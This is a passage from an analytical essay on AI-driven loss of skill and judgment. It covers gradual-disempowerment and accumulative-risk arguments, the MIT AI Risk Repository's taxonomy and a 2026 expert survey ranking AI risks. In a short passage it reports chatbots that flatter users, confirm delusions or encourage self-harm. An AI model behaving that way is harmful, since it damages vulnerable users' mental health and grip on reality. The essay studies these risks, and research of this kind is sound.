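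### Harm C under the four common headings

The categories of misalignment, economic disruption, geopolitics and governance each leave out something that is easier to see in an imaginary town. Its residents and councillors consult an AI assistant about every public question. The assistant summarises proposals accurately, sets out the arguments on both sides and recommends a decision when asked. After ten years, hardly anyone can read a budget or spot a bad argument without it. Everyone still has a job, and election turnout is as high as ever.

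It is hard to call the assistant misaligned, because it did exactly what people asked and a tester would find nothing wrong with its answers. The broader definition, which includes conflict with society's interests, might cover the case. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the word "alignment" to economies and states as well as AI systems, using it to mean how far they satisfy what people want. In that sense the town has become misaligned, even though its assistant hasn't. This usage is coherent, but a company's checks for misalignment in its models won't cover the town.

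"Economic disruption" doesn't fit well either, because the town may be richer than before. Output can rise while skill falls, as with the Chinese students' homework and exams. The heading does cover people who stop learning because their work has disappeared, or because they expect it to. Kulveit and colleagues call the second case "anticipatory disinvestment". Once a task looks likely to be automated, companies and workers have less reason to invest in the skill, so it declines before the AI can do the job. The shortage of skilled people then makes the AI more necessary. This loss of skill could go on for years without showing up in unemployment figures.

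Geopolitics can explain why a government doesn't intervene, since it may fear that insisting on slower human officials would put it behind its rivals. But the townspeople would lose their judgment in the same way even if their country had no rivals.

Governance comes closest, since the town will clearly be governed worse. But its laws on AI might still be exemplary, with independent audits and a rule that a human must make every final decision. The councillors follow that rule, but they can no longer tell whether the recommendation in front of them is any good.

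A government could therefore end up with towns like this one even if it acted under all four headings by testing the assistant, retraining workers, signing a treaty and passing a good law.

### How slow losses could become catastrophic

The town has been harmed, but it hasn't suffered a catastrophe. Anyone who puts harm C on a list of catastrophic risks has to explain how a slow loss could end in disaster. Kulveit and colleagues point to an earlier version of this idea in a 2002 taxonomy by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which included futures in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or its core values. But the philosopher Toby Ord later described an existential catastrophe as, by its nature, a single decisive event, which rules out slow losses.

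In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the usual view of existential risk from AI the decisive hypothesis, in which an extremely capable AI causes an abrupt disaster. She proposes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until some event triggers a collapse from which society can't recover.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a society can recover from any shock smaller than 100 on some scale. A shock larger than 100 occurs about once every 1,000 years, and one larger than 50 about once every 50 years. If a series of lesser harms, none of them close to destroying the society, reduces what it can survive from 100 to 50, its chance of collapse in a given year rises from 0.1% to 2%.

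Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a story set in 2040. AI has polluted public debate, surveillance has weakened trust in institutions, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People have learned to distrust what they see and hear, which makes it harder to restore order, and governments fail to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

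Public judgment matters in Kasirzadeh's scenario because it helps a society recover, which makes it part of the "ability to cope" in Hendrycks and Mazeika's formula. But she describes citizens who reason badly because AI has deceived them, and doesn't discuss people who are simply out of practice. The two problems could be connected, since someone who no longer weighs evidence is presumably easier to deceive.

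Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe that could happen without any collapse. They first ask why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people deliberately steer these systems by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The other part, which is easy to overlook, is that the systems depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

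In the next step, AI removes the need for people. Companies and governments that keep humans in roles where they are slower or more expensive than AI lose ground to those that don't. People also lose bargaining power, because a strike achieves little when AI can do the job. Institutions that already profit from harming people can also use AI to do so more efficiently.

Kulveit and colleagues think that when a healthy institution tries to correct a failing one, it can make things worse. Suppose a government taxes the profits of AI companies and pays everyone an income. This deals with poverty but moves the problem from the economy to politics, because citizens now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, the companies can use their growing wealth to influence the law and public opinion.

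Gradual disempowerment ends with people unable to command resources or affect what happens to them. They may still live comfortably, or AI systems may outbid them for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues consider a permanent loss of human influence an existential catastrophe. It could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

The gradual disempowerment argument is mostly about losing power, which is different from losing ability. People with excellent judgment would still be in trouble if nobody needed their work or had to listen to them. But losing that judgment would make things much worse. Once institutions no longer need people, votes and other deliberate choices are nearly all the influence people have left, and these do little good if voters can't tell what is happening. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask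 AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law already is. If those politicians could still judge the answers, they might notice that people were losing influence and stop it.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, the proportion of popular content that humans create, and the complexity of legislation. These measurements would be useful for showing how much people still take part, but oddly, none of them measures how well people would reason if they had to.

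### Is the argument sound?

Nobody has measured whether effects on individuals extend to society as a whole, and the International AI Safety Report calls that step highly speculative. Some estimates go far beyond what the evidence supports. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control in a way that leads to its extinction.

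Kasirzadeh considers the objection that cumulative effects may be impossible to track. She replies that the complexity is realistic, and that it is a reason to monitor thresholds and early warning signs. This is a reasonable research plan, but it doesn't answer the objection, because she doesn't say where the thresholds lie and acknowledges that researchers have yet to build and validate models of how the feedback works.

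Lists of catastrophic risks are full of things nobody has measured. Hendrycks and Mazeika call all eight of their hazards speculative, so it would be inconsistent to drop only enfeeblement for lack of data. But researchers can learn about some risks faster than others. A company can test this year whether a model will help with a biological weapon. Finding out whether AI has made a country's people worse at reasoning might take decades, and there may be no country without AI for comparison. Researchers can still test some of the steps that would lead to that decline, for example whether councillors who rely on an AI assistant miss budget errors that other councillors catch.

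Kasirzadeh also answers the point that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected. She cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can travel quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, and if anything it is an example of the world recovering.

Jedlička (2026) offers a different criticism in *Why do we need social singularity*, arguing that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In Jedlička's view, they treat technology as a force that acts on people, and they include only feedback that makes matters worse. Borrowing a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, Jedlička says that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička argues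 that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and push back when they feel that something threatens their freedom.

The charge is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, and she draws the path to collapse as a zigzag to allow for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, regulation and the "cultural antibodies" that societies slowly developed against spam and online propaganda. They expect these defences to fail, because AI changes culture faster than people can learn and because those who hold back lose out to those who don't. But Jedlička is right that neither paper establishes how strong the resistance would be, which is a serious gap because the argument depends on resistance being too weak. The shrinking exam losses among the Chinese students may also be a sign of adaptation.

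Resistance wouldn't necessarily make the future safe. Jedlička expects that the mere anticipation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict, and calls such a break in society a "social singularity".

Harm C complicates the appeal to adaptation, because people need judgment to adapt. Their judgment was intact when they learned to live with earlier technologies, so the past may be a poor guide if AI weakens their ability to notice a problem and argue about it. A lack of public alarm doesn't by itself prove that this damage has been done. On present evidence, most people are still able to object, which is a reason to think that the decline could still be stopped.

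Someone who accepts all this might still want to keep lists of catastrophic risks short. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that existential risks differ from ordinary ones because humanity has to prevent every one. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people within months, while a lost skill may come back with practice. A small team that has to choose between the two should work on the pandemic.

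Kasirzadeh argues that separate lists for social and catastrophic risks leave gaps in which harms can build up unnoticed. She calls this the "risk fragmentation problem". She proposes central control of the most advanced AI, modelled roughly on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts accumulative risk as one of several independent catastrophic risks, and argues that a country that built an aligned, human-level AI first would not have dealt with the others by doing so.

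The case for short lists justifies giving enfeeblement less attention than pandemics, but it doesn't justify filing enfeeblement under automation, where a reader may mistake it for unemployment. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves say that the awareness, prudence and wisdom of leaders help keep dangerous technology safe, so even a team that cares only about the worst outcomes has a reason to ask whether AI is weakening these qualities. Their 2022 list had only eight items, and two of them covered this question.

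## The MIT AI Risk Repository

Hendrycks and Mazeika listed only eight hazards, so limited space could explain most of their omissions. The AI Risk Repository, the MIT team's database, doesn't have that limit. The newest version, which Slattery and colleagues published in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026, contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. All three test harms fit somewhere in it, but lost skill has no category of its own, although an early draft named it in a heading. About half the frameworks have no entry on either overreliance or lost autonomy.

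### How the team collected the risks

Slattery and colleagues began with a systematic search, which follows rules set in advance so that others can check it. In April 2024 they searched Scopus, a large index of academic papers, and seven servers for unpublished papers. They looked for documents that mentioned AI, some word for risk, and a framework, taxonomy or review. The search, citations and suggestions from experts produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts with software that used their earlier choices to put the most promising records first. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025 experts and members of the public had suggested another 122 documents, of which the team accepted 31.

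The team wanted broad classifications, so it excluded documents about a single industry, place or kind of risk, as well as anything not in English. This kept the project manageable, but it means the repository mostly records risks that generalists think of and omits much of the specialist writing on the test harms. For example, a classification of how AI affects doctors' skills would be excluded because it covers one industry, and a classification of the psychological harms of chatbots because it covers one kind of risk.

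The researchers then copied out each framework's categories and subcategories of risk, keeping as close as they could to the original wording. This step can easily miss a risk that an author discusses only in passing. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave enfeeblement its own entry in their 2022 list of risks, and the MIT team marked that list as covering the loss of human agency. The 2023 overview by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside discusses enfeeblement and chatbot lovers only briefly, and the MIT team did not mark it as covering any risk from human-computer interaction.

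### Starting from Weidinger's taxonomy

The team sorted the risks using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. Researchers choose the existing classification that seems to suit their material best and use it to sort a sample. They then change the categories to accommodate whatever didn't fit, and repeat the process until nearly everything has a place. This is faster than creating categories from scratch, but the starting classification influences what the researchers notice.

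The team started with a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It was one of the most comprehensive available, and other researchers cited it often. It had six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards such as leaks of private data, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. Weidinger and colleagues also labelled each risk as already observed or only anticipated.

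Their entries on human-computer interaction mostly concern chatbots that seem human. For example, a chatbot might reinforce a stereotype by presenting itself as a woman. People might also rely on it too much, reveal private information to it or let it manipulate them. In 2022 the stereotypes counted as observed and the other three risks as anticipated. None of these entries describes harm A, in which a doctor loses skill while working with software. A program that draws a box around a suspicious patch of tissue doesn't seem human, and the doctor may be right to trust it.

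After sorting 100 risks, one of the MIT researchers added a category for technical failures and safety, and subcategories for competitive pressure and governance failure. The revised draft also had a new subcategory called "Delegating essential decisions to AI, causing loss of skills, autonomy, or meaning". In the next draft this became "Loss of human agency and autonomy", which doesn't mention skills. The team said it had changed several labels in that round so that they would apply to more than language models. That doesn't explain this change, since people can lose skills by delegating decisions to any kind of AI.

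The idea remains in the definition, which briefly mentions cognitive enfeeblement. According to a longer description, people who hand over creative and analytical tasks may become less able to think critically and solve problems independently. But most people who use a taxonomy see only the labels. This matters because other researchers have since asked experts to rank these subdomains and have used them to classify laws and reported incidents.

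The team added two more subdomains in other ways. Late in the drafting, it split misalignment in two, separating an AI system's goals from its dangerous capabilities, which brought the total to 23 for the first public version in August 2024. In April 2025 it added a 24th, for risks that arise when many AI systems interact. The main source was a report by Hammond and colleagues solely about this subject. Using it seems to conflict with the rule against documents about a single kind of risk, but the exception was sensible because it filled a gap. The team could do the same for cognitive harms if someone suggested a good taxonomy of them. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists nine frameworks that the team added in December 2025, which contributed about 200 more risks but no new subdomain.

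### Seven domains and three causal questions

The finished domain scheme groups risks by the kind of hazard or harm:

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
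| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use (5.1); loss of human agency and autonomy (5.2) |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; economic and cultural devaluation of human effort (6.3); competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
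| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

In the repository, misalignment and governance failure, two of the four common headings, are each a single subdomain. Economic disruption is spread over several subdomains, and the closest match for geopolitics is competitive dynamics, which covers races between companies as well as between states. Human-computer interaction has a whole domain, which is more than it has in most classifications.

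The causal scheme classifies each risk by entity, intent and timing, with an "other" option for each. It developed from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy of how AI systems might become dangerous. In the 2026 version, the team attributed 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. It classified 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and placed 62% after deployment and 13% before.

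"Other" used to mean that a risk was caused by something other than people or AI, or that its cause was unclear. Slattery and colleagues now also use it for risks that come from the interaction between people and AI, although *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, on the project's website, keeps the older definition. The change is an improvement for the test harms, since emotional dependence on a chatbot involves both the person and the chatbot. But about a fifth of all risks now have "other" as their cause, and the total doesn't separate those that involve interaction from those whose sources were vague.

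### What the frameworks cover

Slattery and colleagues gave a detailed breakdown in April 2025, when the repository had 1,612 risks from 65 frameworks. They could sort risks from 63 of these. The following figures compare that version with the one from 2024, which had 777 risks from 43 frameworks:

| Category | Share of risks, 2024 | Share of risks, 2025 | Share of frameworks, 2024 | Share of frameworks, 2025 |
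|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations (whole domain) | 24% | 26% | 76% | 75% |
| Human-computer interaction (whole domain) | 8% | 7% | 41% | 49% |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 3% | 2% | 32% | 35% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 4% | 3% | 27% | 33% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 5% | 4% | 24% | 32% |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 1% | 12% | 21% |
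| Unequal performance across groups | 2% | 1% | 20% | 17% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 1% | 1% | 12% | 16% |
| Multi-agent risks | – | 3% | – | 5% |
| AI welfare and rights | under 1% | under 1% | 2% | 3% |

AI welfare and multi-agent risks were still the rarest subjects in 2026, appearing in 3% and 7% of frameworks respectively. Overreliance and loss of agency each appear in about a third of frameworks. Pollution of the information ecosystem, which includes part of harm C (a population that reasons and deliberates less well), appears in far fewer.

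The share of frameworks that cover human-computer interaction rose from 41% to 49%, but this may reflect who sent in suggestions more than what authors now worry about. The percentages imply that 17 of the original frameworks covered the topic, compared with about 14 of the 22 that the team added by April 2025. The team found the added frameworks through recommendations rather than a new systematic search, and some of them date from 2023 or earlier.

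An average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, partly because many authors never meant to cover everything. One framework, for example, is a survey of research on AI alignment, so it barely covers copyright or the environment.

When the repository was announced in 2024, its most thorough framework covered 16 of the 23 subdomains that existed then, or 70%. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, said in the announcement that this framework overlooked about 30% of the risks, but the figure measures subdomains, and a single entry on fraud was enough to count as covering fraud. In 2025 the team gave a new maximum of 19 out of 24, or 79%, which seems to be a miscount. The team's table marks 20 subdomains for the framework with that score, by Gipiškis and colleagues, but the totals leave out multi-agent risks. The report by Hammond and colleagues, which covers only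 multi-agent risks, therefore scores zero. The 2026 paper gives the maximum as 20.

Pollution of the information ecosystem is one of the four subdomains that Gipiškis and colleagues missed. A company that adopted their framework, the most complete in the 2025 version, would still have no entry for this part of harm C.

### Sorting harm A

Suppose a framework contains the entry "Doctors who work with detection software miss more tumours when they don't have it." A researcher adding it to the repository has to choose one subdomain, but three are plausible.

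The category "overreliance and unsafe use" covers people who trust or rely on AI in ways that make them dependent on it. The doctor has become dependent, but the definition is mainly about misplaced trust and inappropriate relationships, and the doctor may have relied on the software exactly as much as its accuracy justified.

The subdomain "Loss of human agency and autonomy" mentions cognitive enfeeblement, and its longer description covers skills that fade from disuse. But the label doesn't clearly fit a doctor whose skills have faded but who still examines every patient and makes every decision.

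The category "Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort" includes a "reduced appreciation for human skills". It would apply if the hospital stopped paying for experience or training new specialists. But how much a skill is valued is separate from whether people still have it. A doctor can lose a skill that patients still value highly.

Loss of agency is probably the best of the three choices, because only its description mentions declining ability, though others could reasonably disagree. Coders flag unclear cases for discussion with the core team, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024), and this would probably be one of them. The team has not yet tested whether outsiders using the scheme would sort new risks the same way.

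The causal scheme has a similar problem, because coders follow the original author's wording and can therefore assign different causes to the same event. If the author writes "hospitals let doctors rely on software until their skill fades", coders label the cause human. If the author writes "detection software erodes doctors' skill", they label it AI. They would label "doctors' skill declines as they work with the software" as "other", at least under the new definition.

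This seems to happen in practice. In the 2025 figures, Slattery and colleagues attributed 90% of the risks under false or misleading information to AI. They attributed 29% of loss of agency risks to humans, 26% to AI and 45% to "other". For overreliance, they attributed 45% to humans, 22% to AI and 33% to "other". Authors who write about the last two harms disagree on who or what causes them, or don't specify a cause.

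The cause assigned to a risk could influence what regulators do. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators might address human-caused risks by requiring training and AI-caused risks by setting technical standards. For harm A, training might mean regular sessions without the software, while a technical standard might require the software to wait until the doctor has examined the image. Both remedies are worth trying, but a regulator who looked up only one cause could easily miss the other remedy. The suggestion also doesn't cover risks whose cause is classified as "other".

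Nobody wants doctors to get worse, but their loss of skill could still count as intentional, because the team defines an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Hospital managers who have read the Polish study and still buy the software might expect some loss of skill and accept it to find more tumours. Under this definition, the same harm could change from unintentional to intentional as the evidence for it improves. The timing is clear, because the loss happens after deployment.

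### What one category per risk hides

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks belong to several domains, but they assign each one to the single most relevant subdomain. This prevents double counting and makes the percentages easy to read, but it can also separate related entries. Some entries on lost skill may be under overreliance because the author emphasised trust, and others under loss of agency because the author emphasised delegation. If the coders split ten such entries evenly, each subdomain would gain five, and neither total would show that all ten mentioned lost skill.

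Harm B, in which a user becomes dependent on a chatbot or the chatbot confirms a delusion, is also split across categories. The repository explicitly includes emotional dependence under overreliance. A chatbot that confirms a delusion has also produced false information, and the team's description of that subdomain mentions training that encourages sycophancy. If the chatbot goes on to encourage self-harm, the entry might belong under toxic content. The database therefore has three separate risks, in three different domains, for what a psychiatrist might see as a single patient's illness.

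Harm C is the easiest to misclassify. The imaginary town, whose residents get accurate advice and slowly forget how to judge it, belongs under loss of agency, together with the doctor. It doesn't fit under pollution of the information ecosystem, because that subdomain is defined in terms of personalised misinformation and people who see only what they already believe. So the 16% of frameworks that mention pollution of the information ecosystem mostly cover false content, and they may not address the loss of judgment at all.

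Readers can partly work around this by searching the repository, which is a free spreadsheet that includes quotations from the original frameworks. They can search for "skill" or "critical thinking" and find entries in every domain. The team could also let coders add a secondary subdomain or a tag for the type of harm, which would keep the main percentages unchanged.

### Counting mentions

The percentages in the repository measure what share of frameworks list a risk. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is, so the fact that unfair discrimination appears in 63% of frameworks and overreliance in 32% is no reason to think discrimination is twice as serious.

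The share of risks is an especially poor guide, because it depends on how finely authors divide a subject. An author who splits a topic into 30 kinds of failure adds 30 risks to the database, instead of the one that a single sentence on the topic would add. In 2025, loss of agency and multi-agent risks each made up about 3% of the database, but the entries on loss of agency came from about 21 frameworks and those on multi-agent risks came from three.

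The share of frameworks is a better measure, but it treats the frameworks as independent when many borrow from each other. The repository includes three taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, and the first two cover the same 13 subdomains. All three count as covering overreliance, and none as covering loss of agency. The MIT team also drew on one of them to design the categories it used to sort all three.

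Low coverage is also hard to interpret. A subject can be rare because authors overlooked it, because it is new, or because most of them considered it and decided it didn't matter. Slattery and colleagues think that AI welfare and multi-agent risks deserve more attention, and they may be right, but deciding between these explanations requires evidence about the risk itself. The experiments on students and doctors now provide some evidence about overreliance and lost skill, though most of it appeared after these frameworks were written.

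More seriously, a database made from existing lists inherits their omissions. In the 2024 announcement by MIT CSAIL, Peter Slattery worried that people who rely on incomplete overviews might "develop collective blind spots". Comparing one list with the other 73 in the repository is a good way to find what its author missed, but it can't reveal a risk missing from all 74. Slattery and colleagues concede that they have probably overlooked some risks for this reason. The lists also come from a fairly narrow group of authors. In 2025, 46 of the 65 frameworks came from the United States, the United Kingdom, China or Germany. A framework written for one country, like the Indian one by Aggarwal and colleagues that includes caste bias, would probably fall outside the search rules.

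*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which proposes a classification for AI auditors, makes a more practical criticism. It calls the repository a map of the territory that doesn't show how to measure any single risk. It treats this as a consequence of the repository's breadth rather than a mistake, which seems fair, since nobody could realistically write tests for all 1,725 risks.

But the MIT team also recommends that companies use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, where the lack of measurements matters. A company that sells detection software could address "loss of human agency and autonomy" by showing that a doctor makes every final decision. A reviewer who read only the label would accept this. To find out whether doctors were losing skill, the company would have to switch the software off for some examinations and count what the doctors missed, as the researchers in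 Poland and Norway did.

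## The 2026 survey of 272 experts

The MIT repository shows how often authors mention a risk, but not how likely or severe the risk is. To estimate both, some of the same researchers asked a panel of experts to rate the repository's 24 subdomains. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports that overreliance came eighth when experts named the risks that worried them most, but only 20th when they rated severity. This may be partly because the rubric that defined minor, severe and catastrophic harm for the experts covers ten kinds of harm, but not damage to people's reasoning or mental health.

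### Three rounds and two scenarios

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 participants completed all three. Participants came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. To qualify, a person needed two years of relevant work or at least three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk.

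For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the survey, told experts who foresaw several kinds of harm to use the highest level. Each expert did this once for a "business as usual" scenario with no new safeguards against AI risks, and once for a scenario in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

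Experts rated severity only for risks in which they said they had expertise. As a result, 111 people rated overreliance and 127 rated loss of human agency, compared with 34 who rated environmental harm.

These were the five most severe risks under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
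| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic safeguards, five were still above 10%, and all 24 were at 5% or more. The paper gives exact scores only for the top five and plots the others in a chart. Overreliance and loss of agency are not among the five that stayed above 10%, so both must be between 5% and 10% with safeguards.

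Risks can rank differently by mean severity than by chance of catastrophe. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the experts gave environmental harm a 17% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. That is higher than the figure for false information, but environmental harm is not in the top five by mean severity because the mean also depends on the four lower severity levels.

### What counts as a catastrophe

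Press coverage such as Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) focused on the top five and the 10% figure. That figure covers any harm at the catastrophic level, which can be a million deaths but can also be a financial loss of $100 billion, so it is not a 10% chance of a million deaths. Over five years, the financial threshold works out to $20 billion a year. One expert thought that AI-assisted scams already cost more than that. Another calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the result would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was going well overall.

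Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which also counts as catastrophic, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They warn that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, produced probability estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

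The absolute numbers therefore deserve less weight than the ranking. But a rubric that makes some kinds of harm easier to record than others will distort the ranking.

### Ten kinds of harm

The full rubric defines all five levels for each kind of harm. Two of the levels are enough to show how it works:

| Kind of harm | Substantial (3) | Catastrophic (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 1–99 casualties | More than a million deaths |
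| Infrastructure damage | Several towns lose services | Several countries lose power |
| Property damage | $1 million to $100 million | $100 billion or more |
| Financial loss | $1 million to $100 million | $100 billion or more |
| Environmental damage | Severe damage to an ecosystem | Devastation across a continent |
| Toxic or malicious content | Incitement to violence that affects thousands | Societies can no longer tell what is true |
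| Differential treatment | Institutionalised discrimination | Systemic oppression worldwide |
| Human and civil rights | Major violations affecting thousands | Complete abolition of rights |
| Democratic norms | Systematic voter suppression | Collapse of democracy worldwide |
| Privacy | Breach affecting up to a million people | Total surveillance |

Saeri and colleagues seem to have meant to include psychological harm in their scale, but it has no column for psychological harm or wellbeing. In their supplement, they say they wanted the scale to work for physical, financial, psychological and societal harm, and in their methods they list wellbeing among the intangible harms it covers.

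The team adapted the rubric from two sources, which it describes as the best available. One is a 2023 harm framework by Hoffmann and Frase at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The other is a set of severity scales by Simon Mylius, one of the survey's many authors. The paper doesn't explain whether psychological harm was already missing from these sources or was lost in the adaptation. Six experts tried out the survey while thinking aloud. The one change to the rubric that the team reports making afterwards was to raise the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion.

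Each of the three test harms only partly fits the rubric. If patients die because the doctor in harm A misses their tumours, an expert can record the deaths as physical harm. But the rubric has no column for the doctor's lost skill, so an expert can record nothing if the software never fails and no patient suffers.

Harm B is dependence on a chatbot, or a delusion that the chatbot confirms. An expert could record a suicide for this harm, and one who reads "injuries" broadly could also include a psychotic episode. But if a person withdraws from friends for three years and stays physically well, an expert would have trouble placing that harm anywhere.

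Harm C, a population that reasons and deliberates less well, appears only at the catastrophic level for toxic content, which includes an "inability to discern facts". The lower levels describe slurs, harassment and radicalisation, so an expert who expects people to become moderately worse at weighing evidence, with no increase in toxic content, has no level to choose.

The experts' written comments suggest that they dealt with cognitive harm by converting it into money or deaths. One justified a rating for overreliance by pointing to lawyers who filed briefs with citations made up by an AI, which could "easily cost $10k for a single case". Another gave loss of agency a 10% chance of severe harm, mainly because of suicides linked to the use of AI as a therapist. These are reasonable ways to use the rubric, but legal costs are a poor measure of how the profession changes when lawyers stop reading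 their sources.

### How a missing column lowers a score

The mean severity of a risk is the sum of each level multiplied by its probability:

mean severity = 1 × P(negligible) + 2 × P(minor) + 3 × P(substantial) + 4 × P(severe) + 5 × P(catastrophic)

Suppose an expert is 80% sure that by 2030 AI will have left tens of millions of people lastingly worse at reasoning, but expects it to cause few deaths and little financial loss. With the existing ten columns, the expert might put 60 points on negligible harm, 30 on minor and 10 on substantial. Now suppose the rubric had an eleventh column that classed such a loss of reasoning as severe. Because experts must use the highest level that applies, 80 points would move to severe, and the other 20 would stay spread as before:

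| Level | Points with ten columns | Points with an eleventh column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | 60 | 12 |
| 2 Minor | 30 | 6 |
| 3 Substantial | 10 | 2 |
| 4 Severe | 0 | 80 |
| 5 Catastrophic | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean severity** | **1.5** | **3.5** |

The expert's beliefs are the same in both cases, but the score rises from near the bottom of the scale to just above the highest score in the real survey. The result depends heavily on how the new column is written. If the column classed the same loss as only substantial, the mean would be 2.7.

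The numbers are invented, and the real effect is probably smaller. Experts estimated at least a 5% chance that overreliance would lead to catastrophe even with safeguards, so many of them must have put some of its consequences under one of the columns.

A risk can also score highly without a column of its own. Competitive dynamics between AI developers had no column but tied for the highest severity, apparently because experts counted the accidents and conflicts that a race might cause. They could have treated overreliance the same way, by counting the errors people make when they no longer check an AI's answers. Perhaps they did, and concluded that these errors would do only moderate damage by 2030. That view would be defensible, since experiments so far have found little evidence of lasting harm.

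### Eighth in concern, 20th in severity

The researchers also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. For this question, the experts saw the whole list and didn't use the rubric. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and more than 21% chose each of the next four risks. Overreliance came eighth.

Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations for why it did so much better here than on severity. One is that vivid examples of risks outside their own field may sway people. The other is that experts care about things "the severity rubric does not fully capture".

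The published results can't distinguish between these explanations, because different groups answered the two questions, and in different ways. Perhaps the 161 people who didn't claim expertise in overreliance had read alarming stories about chatbots, and their answers raised its place in the list of concerns. Or perhaps the 111 specialists were just as worried but had no suitable column to record their worry in.

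Breaking down the concerns by expertise would help test whether salience explains the result. If the specialists chose overreliance no more often than everyone else, salience would look more likely. If they chose it much more often, that would count against salience, but only weakly, since most people think their own subject is important. A better test would compare them with specialists in other risks, to see whether they favoured their own subject by a similar amount. The team has made its data public, so other researchers may be able to make these comparisons.

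The questions also combine opinions differently. If a fifth of experts think overreliance is one of the most serious risks and the rest think it is trivial, it will do well in a vote for the top three but have a low average severity rating.

Timing may also matter, because both questions were about harm by 2030. One expert chose loss of agency partly because "all the leverage for avoiding the worst case scenarios" might fall within the next five years. On that view, much of the damage could come after 2030 and so wouldn't count toward the severity score. Another expert, who chose overreliance, described it as an erosion of judgment that "evolves silently" and becomes very hard to reverse. Saeri and colleagues say that the thresholds may be easier to picture for security risks than for gradual social change.

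The ranks may also exaggerate the differences between risks. Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, and the intervals for their chances of causing a catastrophe overlap. A small change to the rubric could lower a risk by several places.

The rubric had no column for cognitive and psychological harm, which probably lowered the score for overreliance, but nobody knows by how much. The simplest way to find out would be to repeat the survey with a new panel and give a randomly chosen half of the experts a rubric that includes this column. Until then, officials dividing a budget shouldn't treat 20th place as evidence that overreliance is unimportant.

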